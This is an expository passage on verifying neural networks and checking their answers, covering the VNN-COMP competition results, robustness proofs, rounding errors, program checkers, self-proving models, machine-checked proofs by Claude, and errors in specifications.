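In an early success, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified small networks for ACAS Xu, a drone version of the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. The networks choose a turn instruction from five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property requires that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This specification is only partial, because it does not determine which turn would be right.

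There are 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLU units, and ten properties to check, which make 186 questions. Originally, each question took from seconds to days to answer, and some runs never finished. The networks are now a standard test in an annual competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2026, three programs answered all 186 questions, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds per question.

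Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. In 2026, 13 programs took part. The main part of that competition had 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The table shows its results on six sets of questions. The time limits are averages.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
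|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

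How hard a network is to verify depends on the operations inside it and the range of inputs in the question, as well as its size. The program settled every question about VGGNet16 but failed to settle many about transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters.

### What a proof about a network covers

Proofs about image classifiers usually try to show that small changes to one picture won't change the answer. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255. If every value may change by up to 2, there are up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible versions of the photograph. No test could try them all, but a proof can cover them. However, it covers only those versions, out of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, so it does not apply to other photographs.

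Classifiers trained to make even these limited proofs easier are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way. The most accurate one gets 85% of CIFAR-10 test photographs right, while ordinary classifiers get well over 95%. α,β-CROWN proved that this classifier gives the right label to every slightly changed version of 60% of the photographs. For another 14%, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

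The sentence classifiers show how hard it is to describe a set of valid inputs. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network then classifies the list. The test's designers wrote variations of each sentence, for example with typing errors or different wording, and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a new paraphrase whose list falls outside it. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also leaves out the language model, which does most of the computation.

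A verification program can itself be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition received penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples. One program received 955 penalties, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug. The winner received one. The second-placed program received none, although its developers used an AI coding agent to write it over two months.

The competition also accepts a program's claim that a property holds, unless another program produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, bases such claims on a search through sampled inputs, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that an independent program can check.

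### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Many verification methods treat a model's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so a computer using it calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0. If it subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets the right answer, 1. A neural network adds thousands of numbers, and the order can differ between processors. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that people run.

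This caused a problem in earlier competitions, which allowed counterexamples to break the rules slightly. One program could prove a claim while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs, and both could count as right. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output comes within 0.0001 of violating the claim without violating it, the program that found the counterexample still gets points, but programs that reported a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still turn out differently on other software.

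A safety margin can keep a proof valid despite rounding errors. In the example above, exact arithmetic gives a maximum of 0.5 and the specification allows 0.6, so the proof still holds if the rounding errors add up to less than 0.1. Verification programs can also include rounding errors in their bounds, which makes the bounds looser.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Bounding methods treat a network as a long formula, without regard to what its parts do. Someone who understands the parts may be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tries this with small transformers that output the largest of several numbers.

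Suppose a network must output the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Checking every possible input takes about 17 million runs. But if the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it, a proof can follow the same steps. In simplified form, the proof checks that the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of values gets more attention, then bounds how much the remaining numbers could interfere.

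Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of its workings gave tighter bounds. These proofs establish a minimum accuracy, so unless that minimum is 100%, the network may still have inputs on which it always fails.

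The main obstacle to a proof is the part of the network that no explanation covers. It looks like random noise, and much of it may cancel out in practice. A proof cannot assume that it does, so it must allow for the worst case at every step, and these allowances compound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that such proofs give stronger guarantees than methods that can only query a model, but do not yet scale to the larger problems it studies.

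### Checking one answer

Checking an answer can be far easier than proving that a model always gives the right one. Finding two factors of 10,403 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 101 by 103 to confirm them. The check is equally good whether the factors came from a person, a conventional program or a neural network.

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave a general definition of program checking. A checker receives a program and one input, and it may run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must report a fault with high probability. If the answer is right but the program fails on some other input, the checker may do either.

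An older method by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how little computation a check can take. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B. The checker picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two are equal with probability at most 1/2, so the chance that 20 independent checks all miss the error is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual way of calculating AB takes a billion multiplications, while all 20 checks take about 60 million.

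### Correcting an unreliable program

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that a program with a small average error can sometimes provide the right answer to every input. Their method works for linear functions, which satisfy

f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

For example, let f(x) be 7x modulo 101, and suppose that a program P is right on every input except 5. Someone can find f(5) without running P on 5 by picking a random r, say 20, and calculating P(5 + r) − P(r). This gives P(25) − P(20) = 74 − 39 = 35, which is the right answer. The method fails for only two of the 101 possible values of r, 0 and 5.

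In general, suppose that P is wrong on 1% of inputs. Because r is random and the numbers wrap around, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input. Each of the two calls therefore has a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and P(x + r) − P(r) is wrong at most 2% of the time. This is true for any x, including one that P always gets wrong. A majority vote over 11 random choices of r fails only if at least six of the trials are wrong, which happens with probability of at most about

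C(11, 6) × 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

or three times in 100 million. The method turns a low average error into a very low error on every single input.

We can also test P by checking whether P(a) + P(b) = P(a + b) for many random pairs a and b. If the equation holds for these pairs, P is probably close to some linear function, but we need further checks to show that it is the intended one.

Most tasks lack the structure this method needs, because the answer to a chosen input can't be worked out from the answers to random inputs. Adding a random image to a photograph of a pedestrian produces noise, and the label of that noise can't be used to identify the pedestrian. Rewording a question preserves its answer, but the new question is closely related to the old one, so a model may well repeat its mistake. The same problem arises even when comparing two numbers. Adding the same random number to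 both preserves the result of the comparison if neither sum overflows, but ties remain ties, so a model that fails on ties still fails.

### Models that prove their own answers

For other tasks, a model can supply evidence that makes its answer easy to check. Amit and colleagues call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that the answer is right. Their verifier is a program that people write by hand for one task and prove reliable.

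In an interactive proof, the verifier and the model may exchange several messages. In a standard example, a colour-blind person holds two balls that a friend claims are red and green. The person hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

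A verifier must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for every input, some prover can get the right answer accepted.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can get the answer accepted with probability greater than a small number s.

Soundness must hold even against a prover that knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. It therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or on how often an input occurs, although the model's success rate does. If the verifier accepts the model's answers on a share β of inputs from some distribution, then at least a share β − s of the model's answers on that distribution are right, where s is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

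Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass, so s is exactly zero here. For example, 12 fails because it does not divide 30, and 3 fails because the left-hand side is a multiple of 6 for any pair the model gives, so it can never equal 3.

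The researchers trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000, using three methods. In the first, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepts. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own proofs and learns from those that pass. The third is like the first, but the proofs include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical way to find the greatest common divisor. The table shows the results on 1,000 new pairs.

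| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to write proofs made the answers slightly less accurate. But discarding the last model's unproved answers would remove all of its errors, about 1.4% of its answers, along with only another 2.6% that were right. The model also proved some answers that need more steps than the training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than repeat the steps it had seen.

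In theory, interactive proofs exist for any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory. But someone has to design a verifier for each task, and the verifier is useful only if checking an answer takes less work than finding it. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

Their reinforcement method, usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has since become common in training language models. It can make right answers more frequent, but it doesn't guarantee that an unchecked answer is correct.

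### Machine-checked mathematics and software

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq extend the same idea to any claim that people can write in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. As with AlphaProof, a model's false steps only waste time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that people have verified the checker itself, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing.

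Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but a reader can learn what it establishes by studying only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

Software has so many possible inputs that a proof can establish far more than testing can. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*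 (2026).

The project turned existing tests into specifications. A test runs part of a library on one input after another to see whether it crashes. The corresponding specification requires that the same test program finish normally on every input below a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of the result:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library, and not every way of using the libraries.
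- It covers inputs under 64 megabytes.
- It assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
- It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

The number of possible inputs below the size limit has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not replace the proof. The proof covers the compiled machine instructions, so a compiler mistake cannot invalidate it, but a version compiled for another type of processor would need its own proof.

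Trying to prove these properties also exposed errors that years of testing had missed. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs. One of them could make libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, write beyond the memory set aside for it.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong results. For example, a compression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy a no-crash specification. Claude proved the stronger claim that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows the published standard for its data format. That standard already defined the correct output, which is unusual for software and even rarer for the tasks people give to language models.

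### A perfect proof of the wrong claim

The kernel of a proof assistant checks the proof against the specification, so it does not detect errors in the specification itself. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

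Translating a problem from ordinary language into a formal one can also introduce errors, because familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, since there are no negative natural numbers. The statement "a − b + b = a" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but translated literally into Lean's natural numbers, it is false when a is 3 and b is 5. Such a difference can also turn a hard problem into an easy one, and a model may then prove the easy version without anyone noticing.

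Newer models seem to translate much better than Goedel-Prover did in early 2025. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, reports that Claude Code wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the programming problems in the CLEVER collection. CLEVER's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, also accepted 81.3%. Goedel-Prover translated mathematics problems, so its figures are not directly comparable.

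The gap between 98.8% and 81.3% may arise partly because a short description often leaves cases open, such as what a program should do with an empty list, so two reasonable specifications may not be equivalent. Some of the gap may also come from lenient judgement of what is valid. Even at 98.8%, about one specification in 80 would be wrong, and a flawless proof would not show the user which one.

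Several checks can reduce this risk. A person can read the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. A developer can test it on examples, including wrong outputs it should reject, such as the empty list. A developer can also have several models translate the same request and then try to prove the results equivalent. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not errors that the models share.

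### When no proof turns up

A system that returns only proved answers, and abstains otherwise, never violates its specification as long as the checker works, but it may fail to answer. The best self-proving model found no acceptable proof for 4% of its test pairs, although one exists for every pair. A system can also fail to answer because no proof exists. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with checkable rules and enough arithmetic has true statements that cannot be proved within it.

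The network that adds modulo 113 needs no further proof of its answers once someone has checked that it is right on all 12,769 pairs. For the greatest common divisor, a developer could also guarantee correct answers by running Euclid's algorithm whenever the model fails, because the algorithm always finds the answer and the two numbers that prove it. However, the algorithm could then answer every question without the model. A learned model adds most where proofs are hard to find and easy to check, as in research mathematics. In those cases, there is no practical fallback when the model fails.
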